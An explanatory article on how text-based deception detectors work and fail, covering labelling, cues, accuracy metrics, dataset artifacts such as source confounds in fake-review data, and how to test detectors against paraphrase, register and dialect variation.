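# How text-based deception detectors fail when wording, register or dialect changes

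## What deception detectors read, and how the same content can vary

A text-based deception detector is a program that labels a piece of writing deceptive or truthful. Researchers have built thousands of them, for hotel reviews, emails, job advertisements, news articles and transcripts of court hearings. They are appealing because people, including professionals, do little better than chance at telling lies from honest statements unaided. Published detectors do better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) puts their average accuracy at about 74% for equal numbers of lies and truths.

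A text-based deception detector has only the wording to judge. The same content can be expressed in different words, in the style of another situation or in another dialect, and a detector is brittle if such a change alone alters its verdict. This section explains what a detector is meant to find and what it computes.

### Lies, falsehoods and machine-written text

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what its author believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one does not believe, intending someone else to believe it. A lie can therefore be true, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", where guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins, so he lies and sends the guards to the cemetery,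 where the comrade happens to be.

A falsehood is a statement that is untrue, whatever its author believes. Someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith therefore spreads a falsehood without lying. Deception is broader than lying because it includes any communication meant to make someone believe what the author believes to be false, even if the statement itself is true. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully answers that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him the night before.

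Whether a machine wrote a text is a separate question from whether the text is deceptive. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had a language model add short answers to CNN stories. They simulated a responsible user, who keeps only the correct answers, and a malicious user, who keeps only the false ones. Detecting machine-written text does not distinguish the two users, because both publish it and only the malicious one deceives.

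Machine authorship also comes in degrees. The test articles in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) include articles that a model wrote from a title alone, human articles that a model paraphrased or translated, and machine articles that a model rewrote to sound more human. An honest reporter who has a chatbot polish a draft also produces a partly machine-written article, which a detector could mistake for fake news. The detectors tested in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) disproportionately labeled model-written news fake even when it was truthful.

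### What the label "deceptive" records

The literature uses "deception detection" for several tasks whose labels come from quite different places.

For personal statements, the label usually depends on what the author believed. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines English datasets into one collection of 164,085 texts. In its opinion essays, the same person argues for a sincere view on, say, abortion or the death penalty, and then for the opposite view. In messages from the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, the sender marks the lies. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for a claim, such as that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and separately to report what they believed. An argument against the writer's own belief counts as deceptive, even if the claim is correct. Court transcripts are harder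 to label because no one can look up what a witness believed. The researchers who labelled them relied on the evidence and the verdict instead.

For reviews and fraudulent messages, the label mostly records where a text came from. Ott and colleagues, in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), built what became the most reused dataset in the field. Its later, extended version contains 800 reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor and 800 that paid online workers invented. The invented reviews are deceptive because they imply first-hand experience that the writer lacks. As Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) point out in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, a person who writes that a hotel is excellent without having visited it may well believe so. Phishing emails (messages that impersonate a trusted body to extract passwords or money) and bogus job advertisements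 are labelled deceptive because someone identified them as fraud.

News and political claims differ again because their labels tend to record falsehood. The seven-domain benchmark in *Domain-Agnostic Adapter Architecture for Deception Detection* (Boumber, Qachfar and Verma, 2024) includes 12,497 statements by US speakers, graded by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Statements graded from "pants on fire" through "half true" count as deceptive. The grade measures accuracy, so a politician who sincerely repeats a bad statistic ends up in the same class as one who made it up.

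Boumber and colleagues nevertheless put all seven domains, 95,854 texts in all, under one pair of labels. There is a theoretical case for doing so. Verma, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-independent deception*, drop intention from the definition, on the ground that it is notoriously hard to establish, and look at the effect of disclosure instead. An action *A* deceives a target *T* if

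P(C | K(A, T)) < P(C | A)

where *C* is the compliance that the actor wants and *K(A, T)* is the action together with a full and truthful account of what the actor privately knows. Their example is a ready meal whose label promises three and a half minutes and leaves out the time needed to add water. Show the packet to some shoppers, and the packet with an explanation to others; if significantly fewer of the informed shoppers buy it, the label is deceptive. This covers phishing and fake reviews neatly. It also departs from the belief-based definition, since the manufacturer need not believe anything false about its noodles or want anyone else to.

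Loconte and colleagues define the field more narrowly, excluding fake news and the detection of machine-written text from their review as separate fields. Their 74% figure therefore does not cover news detectors. For anyone assessing a product sold as a "deception detector", what its training labels recorded matters more than the name.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose that a hotel review contains this sentence:

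> The staff are always friendly, and they never make us wait.

Developers build a detector by collecting texts with known labels, turning each text into numbers and fitting a model that separates the classes. To score a new text, the detector converts it to numbers in the same way and applies the model.

The simplest way to convert text into numbers is to count words. Each word in the vocabulary has a position in a long list, and the hotel sentence is recorded as a 1 in eleven positions and a 0 in the thousands of others. This loses word order, unless the developer also counts short sequences such as "never make" (n-grams).

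A psychological word list compresses the text further. The standard tool, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), sorts words into categories such as self-reference, negation and emotion, and calculates how much of a text falls into each. The choice of categories is based on theories about cues, the features of a text that might reveal a lie. Inventing a story takes mental effort, so a liar may write more simply. Liars may also distance themselves from what they say by avoiding "I" and "we", and a made-up event may lack the sights, sounds and times of a remembered one. Velutharambath and colleagues adapt a list of cues from earlier work, in which deceptive writing has fewer first-person pronouns and more third-person pronouns, negations and vague terms such as "always". The hotel sentence has one of each: "us", "they", "never" and "always".

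These theories do not always agree with the data or with each other. Gröndahl and Asokan list five studies that linked deception to heavy use of first-person pronouns and four that linked it to light use. Both findings are plausible, because a writer inventing an experience may stay impersonal for lack of real details, or may use "I" and "my" often to sound like a witness.

The third kind of conversion is an embedding. A language model trained on a large body of text turns the sentence into a few hundred numbers or more, which place it near sentences of similar meaning. "Friendly" and "courteous" are unrelated entries in a word count, but they have similar embeddings. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, and the embedding reflects some of the sentence's style as well as its content.

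Next comes the score. A toy detector that uses only the four cues above might compute

z = 0.1 − 0.8 × (first-person pronouns) + 0.3 × (third-person pronouns) + 0.5 × (negations) + 0.4 × (vague terms)

The weights here are invented; in a real detector they come from the training data. With one of each cue, z is 0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z to a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.62. Someone then has to choose a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. The same sentence, scored by the same model, is labeled deceptive at a threshold of 0.6 and truthful at 0.7.

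Real detectors differ mainly in how much of this process the developer specifies by hand:

- **Word-count models** feed counts or word-list categories into a simple statistical method such as logistic regression. A tester can read off the weight of each word. Simple statistical methods of this kind account for nearly half of the 6,136 models in the review by Loconte and colleagues.
- **Fine-tuned models** start from a pretrained language model, such as BERT, and continue its training on labelled deceptive and truthful texts. The training adjusts the model's internal numbers to the task, so the developer chooses no cues, and nobody can simply look up which ones the model uses.
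- **Zero-shot models** are general language models that receive an instruction ("Is this review truthful or deceptive?") and no labelled examples. The answer may be a bare word with no score attached. The wording of the instruction is then part of the detector, and changing it may change the verdicts.

### One sentence in four versions

A paraphrase rewords a text but keeps its meaning. Register is the style suited to a situation, so the same person writes differently in an online review than in a statement to the police. A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a community, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Most English training data are in Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in American schools and newspapers. African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak, is another dialect.

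The table gives the hotel sentence in each form, with the score from the toy detector.

| Version | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (SAE, review) | The staff are always friendly, and they never make us wait. | 0.62 |
| Paraphrase | The employees are friendly every time, and not once do they keep us waiting. | 0.52 |
| Register of a formal statement | Employees are courteous on every visit and at no time keep this guest's party waiting. | 0.65 |
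| Dialect (AAE) | The staff always be friendly, and they don't never make us wait. | 0.73 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the detector flags only the AAE version, because AAE can mark one negation with both "don't" and "never", and the program counts two. At 0.6, it flags every version except the paraphrase, because "every time" is not on the list of vague terms. The weights in this example are invented, so it cannot show how large such effects are in practice. Testers measure that with a flip rate (the share of texts whose verdict changes) or a robustness gap (the drop in performance from originals to variants).

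The AAE sentence is grammatical because it follows the rules of the variety its writer is using. "Be" in AAE marks something that is generally true. A speaker describing staff who are friendly just at this moment might say "the staff friendly", with no verb. SAE has no verb form reserved for that distinction. Double negation is also regular in AAE, as it is in standard Spanish. A typing slip is at most a sign of carelessness, but dialect grammar reflects the community in which the writer learned English. That has no bearing on honesty, so a detector that responds to dialect grammar will repeatedly make extra mistakes about the same people.

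Rewording always changes meaning a little. The formal version's "courteous" is less warm than "friendly", and a human reader might take that warmth as evidence. But the correct label should stay the same, because the guest, the hotel and the claim are the same in every version.

### Counting the mistakes

Take a detector that has processed 1,000 reviews, 100 of them deceptive.

| | Flagged as deceptive | Passed as truthful |
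|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (100) | 70 | 30 |
| Truthful (900) | 90 | 810 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, which in this invented example is (70 + 810) / 1,000, or 88%. A program that called every review truthful would score 90%. The same problem appears in real datasets. When one class makes up 90% of the texts, Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 83.6%, which is also below the 90% a program would score by always choosing the larger class.

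Recall is the share of deceptive texts that the detector catches, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The other 30% is the false negative rate (FNR). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truthful texts that the detector flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of all flags that are correct, here 70 of 160, or about 44%. Precision is low despite the modest FPR because truthful texts are so much more common that the 90 false alarms outnumber the 70 correct flags. An honest writer will care most about the FPR, while a moderator who has to act on each flag will care more about precision.

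F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.54 here. As Boumber and colleagues stress, this version of F1 depends on which class the tester calls positive, and it leaves out the 810 truthful reviews that the detector passed correctly. Macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The truthful class scores 0.93, so macro F1 is 0.73. Two papers could therefore report 0.54 and 0.73 for the same detector, both labelled "F1".

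AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves, is computed from scores instead of verdicts. It is the chance that a random deceptive text scores higher than a random truthful one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. If the verdicts in the table were the only scores available, AUC would be 0.80. Because AUC does not depend on any threshold, it can miss the harm a detector does to writers of a dialect. Suppose that writing in AAE raises every score by the same amount. The ranking of AAE writers' reviews stays the same, and so does the AUC for that group, but more of their truthful reviews cross the fixed threshold, which raises their FPR.

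## Checking what the detector learned from its training data

A detector can do well on new texts without having learned anything about lying, because it can learn any feature that separates deceptive texts from truthful ones in its training data. If the deceptive texts in a collection happen to be shorter, the detector will use length, and it will score just as well on texts held back from the same collection, because those differ in length too. A pattern that separates the classes because of how someone gathered the data is called an artifact. An auditor therefore starts by asking what, besides deception, could have predicted the training labels.

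A detector that has learned to rely on length, punctuation or vocabulary may change its verdict when a text is reworded, because rewording easily changes these features without changing whether the text is honest.

### The cues that theory predicts

Psychologists have reasons to expect lies to read differently from honest writing. Velutharambath and colleagues summarise the main theories, each of which points to cues that an honest writer can also produce.

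Cognitive load, the mental effort of lying, should lead to shorter sentences and fewer words such as "but", "except" and "without", which mark a contrast the writer has to keep track of. But an honest guest might also write shorter sentences with no "except", such as "The room was quiet. Friday was noisy." instead of "The room was quiet except on Friday." Dialect can have a similar effect, since the AAE sentence "the staff friendly" is a word shorter than its SAE equivalent. People writing truthfully in a second language also tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, which can resemble lies.

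A detector may treat a lack of "I" and "we" or extra negations as suspicious because liars supposedly keep themselves out of their stories, a habit called distancing. But complaint forms and police statements also encourage people to replace "We waited an hour at reception" with "There was an hour's wait at reception", which has no pronoun. African American English (AAE) can express one negation with two negative words, so a detector may count it twice. The direction of the pronoun cue also depends on the community. In the studies that Velutharambath and colleagues cite, liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns, while liars from collectivistic cultures used more.

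Counting the sights, sounds, places and times in a text is based on the theory of reality monitoring, the process by which people tell real memories from imagined ones. A guest who could write "The lift rattled behind my headboard until two" can just as truthfully write "The room was noisy at night", which leaves out most of that detail. Dialect can also affect the count if the program uses a word list. A list compiled from American texts might not include "outwith", the Scottish word for "outside", and would then miss a reference to place.

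The verifiability approach looks for details that someone could check, such as names, addresses and exact times, on the theory that liars avoid them. These details should survive a careful paraphrase better than pronouns do, because removing a restaurant's name, for example, removes part of the content. But register can still change how many of them a text contains. A lawyer may ask for every time and place, while a review site may remove the names of staff. Communities also differ in how much they leave the reader to infer.

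All of these cues are weak even before anyone rewords anything. Researchers often express the strength of a cue as *g*, the gap between the average lie and the average truth, measured in standard deviations. With equal numbers of lies and truths, a threshold halfway between the two averages gives

accuracy = Φ(g/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Loconte and colleagues use this formula to convert the results of earlier meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Single cues of the kind that LIWC counts have a *g* of 0.26, or 55.2% accuracy. Verifiable detail has a *g* of 0.49, or 59.7%. Combining several cues could in theory reach about 68%. When a detector scores well above that on a dataset, an auditor should suspect that it has found something else.

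### The hotel reviews and their two sources

The hotel reviews collected by Ott and colleagues are the best-known case in which truthful and deceptive texts come from different sources. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the fake ones came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Every difference between travellers posting on a review site and workers completing a paid assignment therefore also separates the "truthful" class from the "deceptive" one.

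A detector that has learned only to recognise a review's source would label this dataset perfectly. On a booking site where honest and fake reviews arrive through the same form, it would flag anyone who writes like a paid crowd worker. It might flag 10% of the fakes and 10% of the honest reviews, which is no better than picking reviews at random. An honest guest who also does crowd work would be at particular risk.

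Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports and found that 74 of them, about a quarter, used the original or extended hotel data. They warn that the mismatch of sources may have inflated the results.

Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2022), in *Confounds and overestimations in fake review detection*, measured how large such an effect can be, using smartphone reviews. They recruited 1,169 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Phone owners wrote either honest reviews or fake ones that reversed their real opinion. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers and matched them to the Prolific reviews by phone and star rating, as far as they could. This let them compare honest and fake reviews with the source held constant, and then let the source vary. The same type of classifier,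 trained afresh each time, gave these accuracies, with 50% as chance:

| Honest reviews | Fake reviews | What differs | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, owners | Prolific, owners | Honesty | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| Prolific, owners | Prolific, non-owners | Honesty and ownership | 66.2% | 74.2% |
| Amazon, owners | Prolific, owners | Honesty and source | 86.9% | 84.4% |
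| Amazon, owners | Prolific, non-owners | Honesty, ownership and source | 88.1% | 87.8% |

When the honest and fake reviews came from different sources, the classifier scored about 27 points higher on positive reviews and 15 points higher on negative ones. Soldner and colleagues also trained it to separate honest Prolific reviews from presumably honest Amazon reviews. It did almost exactly as well as when the Prolific reviews were fake, so deception had added almost nothing to its performance.

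Differences in wording and punctuation may explain why. Prolific participants wrote "smartphone" and "camera" more often and used more commas. Amazon customers used more personal pronouns and more words about other people, perhaps because they also discussed deliveries and refunds. In the mixed-source data, "smartphone" became one of the strongest signs of a fake, although no theory of lying predicts that. An honest buyer who changed "phone" to "smartphone" would have made their review look more deceptive to the detector.

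These figures come from phone reviews, so they do not show how much of any particular hotel result is due to the source of the reviews. The Amazon reviews may also include some fakes, since sellers have found ways around the verified-purchase mark. The 60% to 70% in the first row may be slightly too high, because the classifier could have gained some accuracy from brand mentions. Owners wrote honest positive reviews about the phone they liked best and fake positive reviews about the one they liked least, and the honest ones mentioned iPhones more often.

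A detector trained on crowd workers' fakes may also miss commercial ones. Soldner and colleagues describe an earlier study of Amazon book reviews in which fakes written by crowd workers differed from fakes that investigative journalists had exposed.

### What the average accuracy hides

The 2026 review by Loconte and colleagues gives the broadest picture of how detectors perform, pooling 3,653 models from 97 datasets. It estimates accuracy at 74.4% for balanced classes, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. About 82% of the reports used English data, and none dealt with fake news. The review could not test statistically for publication bias because papers on classifiers seldom report p-values. If failed detectors tend to go unpublished, the true average accuracy is lower.

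The way researchers collected their texts affected accuracy more than the kind of model did, so a buyer who asks only about the model misses the larger influence. After adjusting for other factors, Loconte and colleagues predict 62.0% accuracy for data collected in offline experiments and 80.5% for data collected in online ones. Fine-tuned models such as BERT gained only 3.5 points over simple statistical methods. Online datasets are usually larger, which may explain part of the gap, and the estimate for offline experiments is imprecise.

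Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on an independent dataset. Predicted accuracy there was 76.4%, compared with 81.1% for cross-validation, in which a model trains on most of one dataset and is tested on the rest, in rotation. (Both numbers exceed 74.4% partly because they include datasets with unequal classes.) The 4.7-point drop is an average, so individual detectors can do much worse. For example, if 85 of 100 detectors stayed at 81.1% on new data and the other 15 fell to 50%, the average would be 76.4%. Loconte and colleagues cite detectors whose accuracy fell to chance when they moved from opinions to statements of intention.

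A new dataset can also contain the same artifact. The third most reused collection in the review pairs genuine customers' reviews with fakes by crowd workers and employees. A detector that learned from the hotel data to recognise crowd workers' writing could do well on this collection and appear to generalise. The two percentages also describe largely different groups of models, so the 4.7-point difference doesn't measure how much any one detector's performance dropped. An auditor needs results for the specific detector on texts collected in a different way.

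### Separating belief from fact

The DEFABEL corpora of Velutharambath and colleagues almost remove these clues. For the later version, each participant saw five pairs of opposing statements, such as "Camels store water in their humps" and "Camels store fat in their humps". Participants picked the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed it and gave their reasons. They then wrote two persuasive arguments, one for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum. The study produced 968 German and 804 English texts.

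In this design, the same person writes an honest and a deceptive text on the same subject for the same fee, so the writer, topic and source give little help in predicting the label. Checking the facts isn't enough either, because someone who believes that camels' humps store water is being deceptive when they argue, correctly, that the humps store fat. In the later version, participants stated their beliefs before writing. In an earlier German version, with 1,031 texts, they did so only afterwards, when writing might already have changed some people's minds.

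The researchers then tested dozens of cues for a correlation with honesty. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here a positive value means the cue is more common in truthful texts. In the three DEFABEL corpora, the largest correlations were only about 0.09 in either direction, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

They ran the same analysis on four older English datasets. In DecOp, a collection of essays for and against the writer's own opinion, honesty had a correlation of 0.30 with the use of "I" and 0.25 with word count. In balanced data, a cue's correlation *r* gives g = 2r/√(1 − r²), and the formula above converts *g* to the accuracy of a detector that uses only that cue. If the data are bell-shaped, a detector using only word count would label about 60% of the DecOp essays correctly, and one using a cue with a correlation of 0.09 would label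 about 54% correctly.

The cues that worked in one dataset often failed or reversed in another. Words about place, which reality monitoring links to honesty, were weakly associated with deception in a set of texts about people's plans for the coming week (−0.10). In DecOp, varied vocabulary, supposedly a sign of honesty, was associated with deception (−0.21). So was "we" (−0.15), although "I" was strongly associated with honesty. A detector that counts all first-person pronouns together would obscure this difference.

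Trained models had the same difficulty. The table gives macro F1 on texts about topics not in the training data. The cue-based column covers four statistical classifiers, and the zero-shot column covers Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini, each given a basic instruction.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Cue-based | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFABEL, English | 0.51 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.44 |
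| DEFABEL, German (later version) | 0.51 | 0.45–0.53 | 0.55 | 0.34–0.46 |
| DecOp opinion essays | 0.53 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.77 | 0.34–0.57 |
| Cross-cultural opinion essays | 0.48 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.60 | 0.34–0.45 |
| Short statements on any topic | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.45–0.71 |

The 0.55 accuracy for German could be due to chance. On a test set of 192 texts, a detector that only guesses would score at least five points above or below 50% about one time in six. The fine-tuned model in the earlier German version failed differently, by labelling every held-out text deceptive. Its accuracy was 57% only because that was the share of deceptive texts in the set.

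The zero-shot models mostly erred in the other direction. Although the prompt put the author's intention above factual accuracy, they caught only 4% to 15% of the deceptive arguments in the English DEFABEL texts. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged just one of 75 honest texts, a false positive rate of about 1% that a vendor could advertise, but it also missed 71 of the 75 deceptive ones.

Mistral's written explanations show where it went wrong, because they usually discussed whether the claims were plausible and seldom the author's intent. Given four arguments about camels, two honest and two deceptive, it labelled all four truthful. When the researchers asked the smaller models to reason step by step before answering, the models labelled many more texts deceptive, but their accuracy did not improve consistently. The larger GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B again tended to label texts truthful. All of these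 models date from 2024 or earlier, so an auditor should test a newer model for this bias rather than assume it. The auditor should settle on the exact instruction before testing, since changing the instruction was enough to reverse the bias.

### No signal, or the wrong task?

Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that earlier detectors succeeded largely because of artifacts. On this reading, lying itself leaves no general mark on a text, and detectors find only marks introduced by the way the texts were collected. Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) similarly suggested, after surveying the literature, that deceptiveness leaves no stylistic trace that is independent of content.

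Prompting experiments give some further support. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.65 on DecOp when its prompt contained a detailed instruction and four labelled essays chosen at random. It scored 0.75 when the four essays were close in meaning to the one it was judging. On the English DEFABEL texts, it scored below 0.5 even with similar examples. One explanation is that DecOp contains regularities that a model can copy from similar essays. But the improvement doesn't prove that these regularities are artifacts, because a genuine cue to deception that is tied to a subject would have the same effect.

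Lies may instead leave a weak signal that this task fails to bring out. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that a persuasive argument requires fluency and confidence whether or not the writer believes it. A participant who misled strangers about camels also had little at stake. The instructions said that the exercise was about arguing well, so some participants may have felt more like debaters than liars. People who lie about a crime, or to someone they know, might write quite differently.

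The debating objection can't be the whole explanation, because participants in DecOp also argued against their own views on request, and a fine-tuned model reached 0.77 there. The subject is a likelier difference. People who have thought for years about abortion or euthanasia have more to say in support of their own view and more reason to write "I", which would make honest essays longer and more personal. This is a real effect of sincerity in that setting, but it might disappear if the liar had prepared or the honest writer was in a hurry.

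The evidence is more consistent with a weak signal of deception that varies with the task than with no signal at all. Soldner and colleagues still got 60% to 70% accuracy after holding source and ownership constant, and pooled studies of single cues come out a little above chance. DEFABEL shows that such a signal can be too small to find even in carefully labelled data. Whether the signal is weak or absent, a detector's success on opinion essays is no reason to trust it with insurance claims.

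### Checks an auditor can run

Most of these checks need only the training data and a simple classifier, so a vendor can't refuse them by saying the detector is secret.

The auditor should first find out who wrote the texts in each class, on what site and under what instructions, and who decided which texts were deceptive. Only 36 of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used a task in which researchers could fully verify the statements. In another 75, researchers had inferred the labels, in some cases from the impressions of human judges, who are barely better than chance at detecting deception.

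**Predicting the source.** The auditor can train a classifier to predict which source an honest text came from. If it does this about as well as the detector judges honesty, as happened with the phone reviews, source could explain the detector's whole score. This comparison is impossible when every honest text has the same source, as in the hotel data. The auditor can then pay crowd workers to write honest reviews of hotels where they have stayed, and run the detector on them. If the detector flags a much larger share of these than of honest TripAdvisor reviews, it is reacting to the source. Before running any test, the auditor should remove text that a website adds, such as "verified purchase", because it reveals the source.

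One check is to train a logistic regression on word count alone. On balanced data it should score close to 50%. On DecOp it would probably score about 60%, so only the part of a detector's score above that should count in its favor. The same test works for the number of commas, the star rating or the date.

**Classifying from topic alone.** An auditor can train a classifier on only the name of the hotel or the brand of the phone, or on only the nouns in each text. If it performs well, the honest and deceptive texts are about different things. The auditor should then retrain the detector with some topics left out and test it on those, as Velutharambath and colleagues did. If people contributed several texts each, all of one person's texts should go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the detector can score well by recognising writers.

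Measuring recall separately for truthful and deceptive texts shows whether a detector calls nearly everything truthful, or nearly everything deceptive, even when its accuracy looks acceptable.

A high score from a shortcut shows only that the detector could have used it. To find out whether it did, the auditor needs a test set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If a detector scores 85% on its own data, where the fakes are shorter, but only 60% on honest and fake texts of equal length, most of its apparent skill probably came from length or something associated with it. The test set has to be large enough to show the difference. With 200 balanced texts, a detector that only guesses will score between about 43% and 57% in 19 tests out of 20.

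## Designing a test of rewording and dialect

A tester can check whether a detector is brittle by running it on a set of texts and on reworded variants of them. The topic, the claim and the correct label stay the same within each pair, so a changed verdict must come from the wording or from randomness in the detector. Comparing two groups of writers doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the groups may also stay at different hotels and complain about different things.

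The tester first chooses the kinds of variation that will occur in use, then makes or collects variants and checks that each one keeps the original text's meaning and label. Next, the tester scores the texts in pairs and breaks down the errors by class and by group of writers. The detector's version, its threshold and any instruction given to a zero-shot model must stay fixed throughout.

### Choosing what to vary

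The variants to test depend on who will write the texts. An insurer whose customers either fill in a form or dictate their claims to an agent needs to test both registers. A review site needs to test the dialects of its reviewers, and it should also expect sellers to reword fake reviews until they pass. A higher false positive rate (FPR) on a dialect harms honest reviewers who write in it, while sellers who get reworded fakes past the detector raise the false negative rate (FNR). A site concerned about both should run two tests, with a limit on the FPR for dialect and a limit on the FNR for rewording.

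Any rewrite changes several things at once, so the test needs a control. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI email assistants still complete a task when the user phrases the request differently. For most styles, they also made a plain rewrite, such as a direct request to compare with an indirect one. In 12 comparisons between plain rewrites and the original requests, only one difference was statistically significant. In that case, concise rewrites cut one assistant's success rate by 9 points, probably because the originals were already terse. Rewriting alone was therefore mostly harmless, so they could attribute the larger losses from the styled rewrites to style.

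A detector test can use plain paraphrases in Standard American English as its control. If the plain paraphrases change as many verdicts as the formal or African American English versions do, neither register nor dialect is the cause.

Chen and colleagues also separated dialect from error. They made one set of requests with learner-like slips, such as missing articles, and other sets in Indian, Singapore, Nigerian and Black South African English. A tester who mixes typing mistakes with dialect grammar can't tell which of them the detector responds to.

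### Four ways to get variants

A program that applies fixed rules gives the tester the most control. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) describes a program of the same name that turns Standard American English text into approximations of 50 English dialects. Its rules come from the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE), a database in which 87 linguists recorded how common each of 235 grammatical features is in 75 varieties. The program covers 189 of these features.

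The program first parses a sentence to find each word's part of speech and its relation to the other words. Each rule applies to one kind of structure. Speakers of Colloquial Singapore English, for example, can form a passive with "give". The rule for this applies to passive sentences that name the doer. It puts "give" after the subject, followed by the doer and the base form of the main verb, so "The guest was scolded by the porter" becomes "The guest give the porter scold".

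The program applies each rule at a rate that depends on how common the feature is in the dialect. The rate is 100% for features that eWAVE lists as obligatory, 60% for those that are neither pervasive nor rare, 30% for rare ones, and zero for those that are absent or undocumented. The "give" passive is therefore routine in the Singapore versions, occasional in the Philippine ones and missing from nearly all the others.

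Because the rules are separate, a tester can apply double negation alone and see whether it changes the detector's verdict. This is especially useful for detectors that count negations or pronouns.

Native speakers checked 92 of the rules and found 74 more than 95% accurate and none less than 81%. But errors add up when several rules change the same sentence. The speakers accepted 82.7% of the transformed questions in Chicano English, a variety spoken in Hispanic communities in the US, and only 66.1% in Indian English, where the program makes more changes. The checking was also uneven, since 29 of the 72 annotators spoke Chicano English and only one spoke urban AAE.

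Nobody uses every feature of a dialect at every opportunity, and the same person may use many with friends but few in a letter to a bank. Suppose a review has room for five optional features and its writer uses each of them 30% of the time, independently. All five would appear in about one such review in 400, but a program that applies every feature wherever it fits will include all five every time. Chen and colleagues ran Multi-VALUE this way, at full density, and therefore call their dialect condition a deliberate worst case.

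Even the program's ordinary output may contain too many dialect features. Ziems and colleagues tested a BERT model on reading-comprehension questions, and its F1 score was 77.2 in SAE, 70.8 in synthetic Indian English and 72.3 on the synthetic versions that native speakers had corrected. The uncorrected text therefore overstated the loss by 1.5 points.

Multi-VALUE also leaves out vocabulary, which could make a test too easy. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) used Multi-VALUE to test disinformation detectors on 50 dialects. They regard the losses they measured as a lower bound because real dialect writing also differs in its words and conventions. Ziems and colleagues disagree, and expect that performance on real dialect should be no worse than on the synthetic text. Both views have some merit, because excess grammar exaggerates the loss and missing vocabulary may hide some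 of it. Which effect is larger will depend on the detector. This kind of test is a stress test, and a vendor shouldn't present its result as the error rate that speakers of the dialect will experience.

**Language-model rewriting.** A language model can change vocabulary and tone as well as grammar, and it can write formal or casual versions without a list of rules. For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite standard test questions in five dialects, giving it three example sentences for each. Native speakers rated samples for faithfulness, fluency and formality, with average scores of at least 6.02 out of 7. Language-model judges rated these versions above Multi-VALUE's in at least 73.9% of comparisons, but the native speakers' ratings are better evidence because one of those judges was GPT-4o, which had written the versions.

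However, a tester who uses a language model to rewrite texts loses control over what changes. The model may drop a detail, soften a complaint or write a caricature of the dialect. It also replaces human writing with machine writing, which some fake news detectors wrongly treat as a sign of falsehood. Also testing a plain paraphrase by the same model helps separate the effect of machine writing from the effect of dialect.

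Chen and colleagues found that a model given a single rewriting request tended to produce the same stock opening repeatedly, so a test using those rewrites would measure the effect of one phrase instead of a style. They had the model write six candidates for each request, each with a different framing, and favored the one whose opening they had used least.

**Human rewriting.** People who speak the dialect can judge what other speakers would write, but having them rewrite text is slow and expensive. To save effort, Ziems and colleagues had native speakers correct Multi-VALUE's output instead of writing from scratch, which yielded 1,498 questions in Chicano English and 5,289 in Indian English. The drawback is that the speakers start from text in which the program has already placed the dialect features.

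Rewriters shouldn't know which texts are deceptive, or they may make those texts sound suspicious. They also aren't lying when they reword someone else's lie. If the effort of lying affected the wording of the original, the rewriter may remove those traces without adding any of their own. The variants can show whether the detector still works on new wording, but a liar who speaks the dialect might write differently.

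**Naturally occurring text.** Real writing has the vocabulary, spelling and density of features that the other methods struggle to reproduce, but two people seldom write the same thing. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by matching reviews from Booking.com. Each of its 22,918 pairs has one review by a user from Taiwan and one by a user from mainland China. Both reviews are about the same hotel, fall in the same broad rating class (negative, neutral or positive) and are of similar length.

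The researchers had six language models predict each review's rating from its text. They made 54 overlapping comparisons of accuracy, and 38 showed a significant difference. The models did better on Mainland Mandarin in 36 of the 38.

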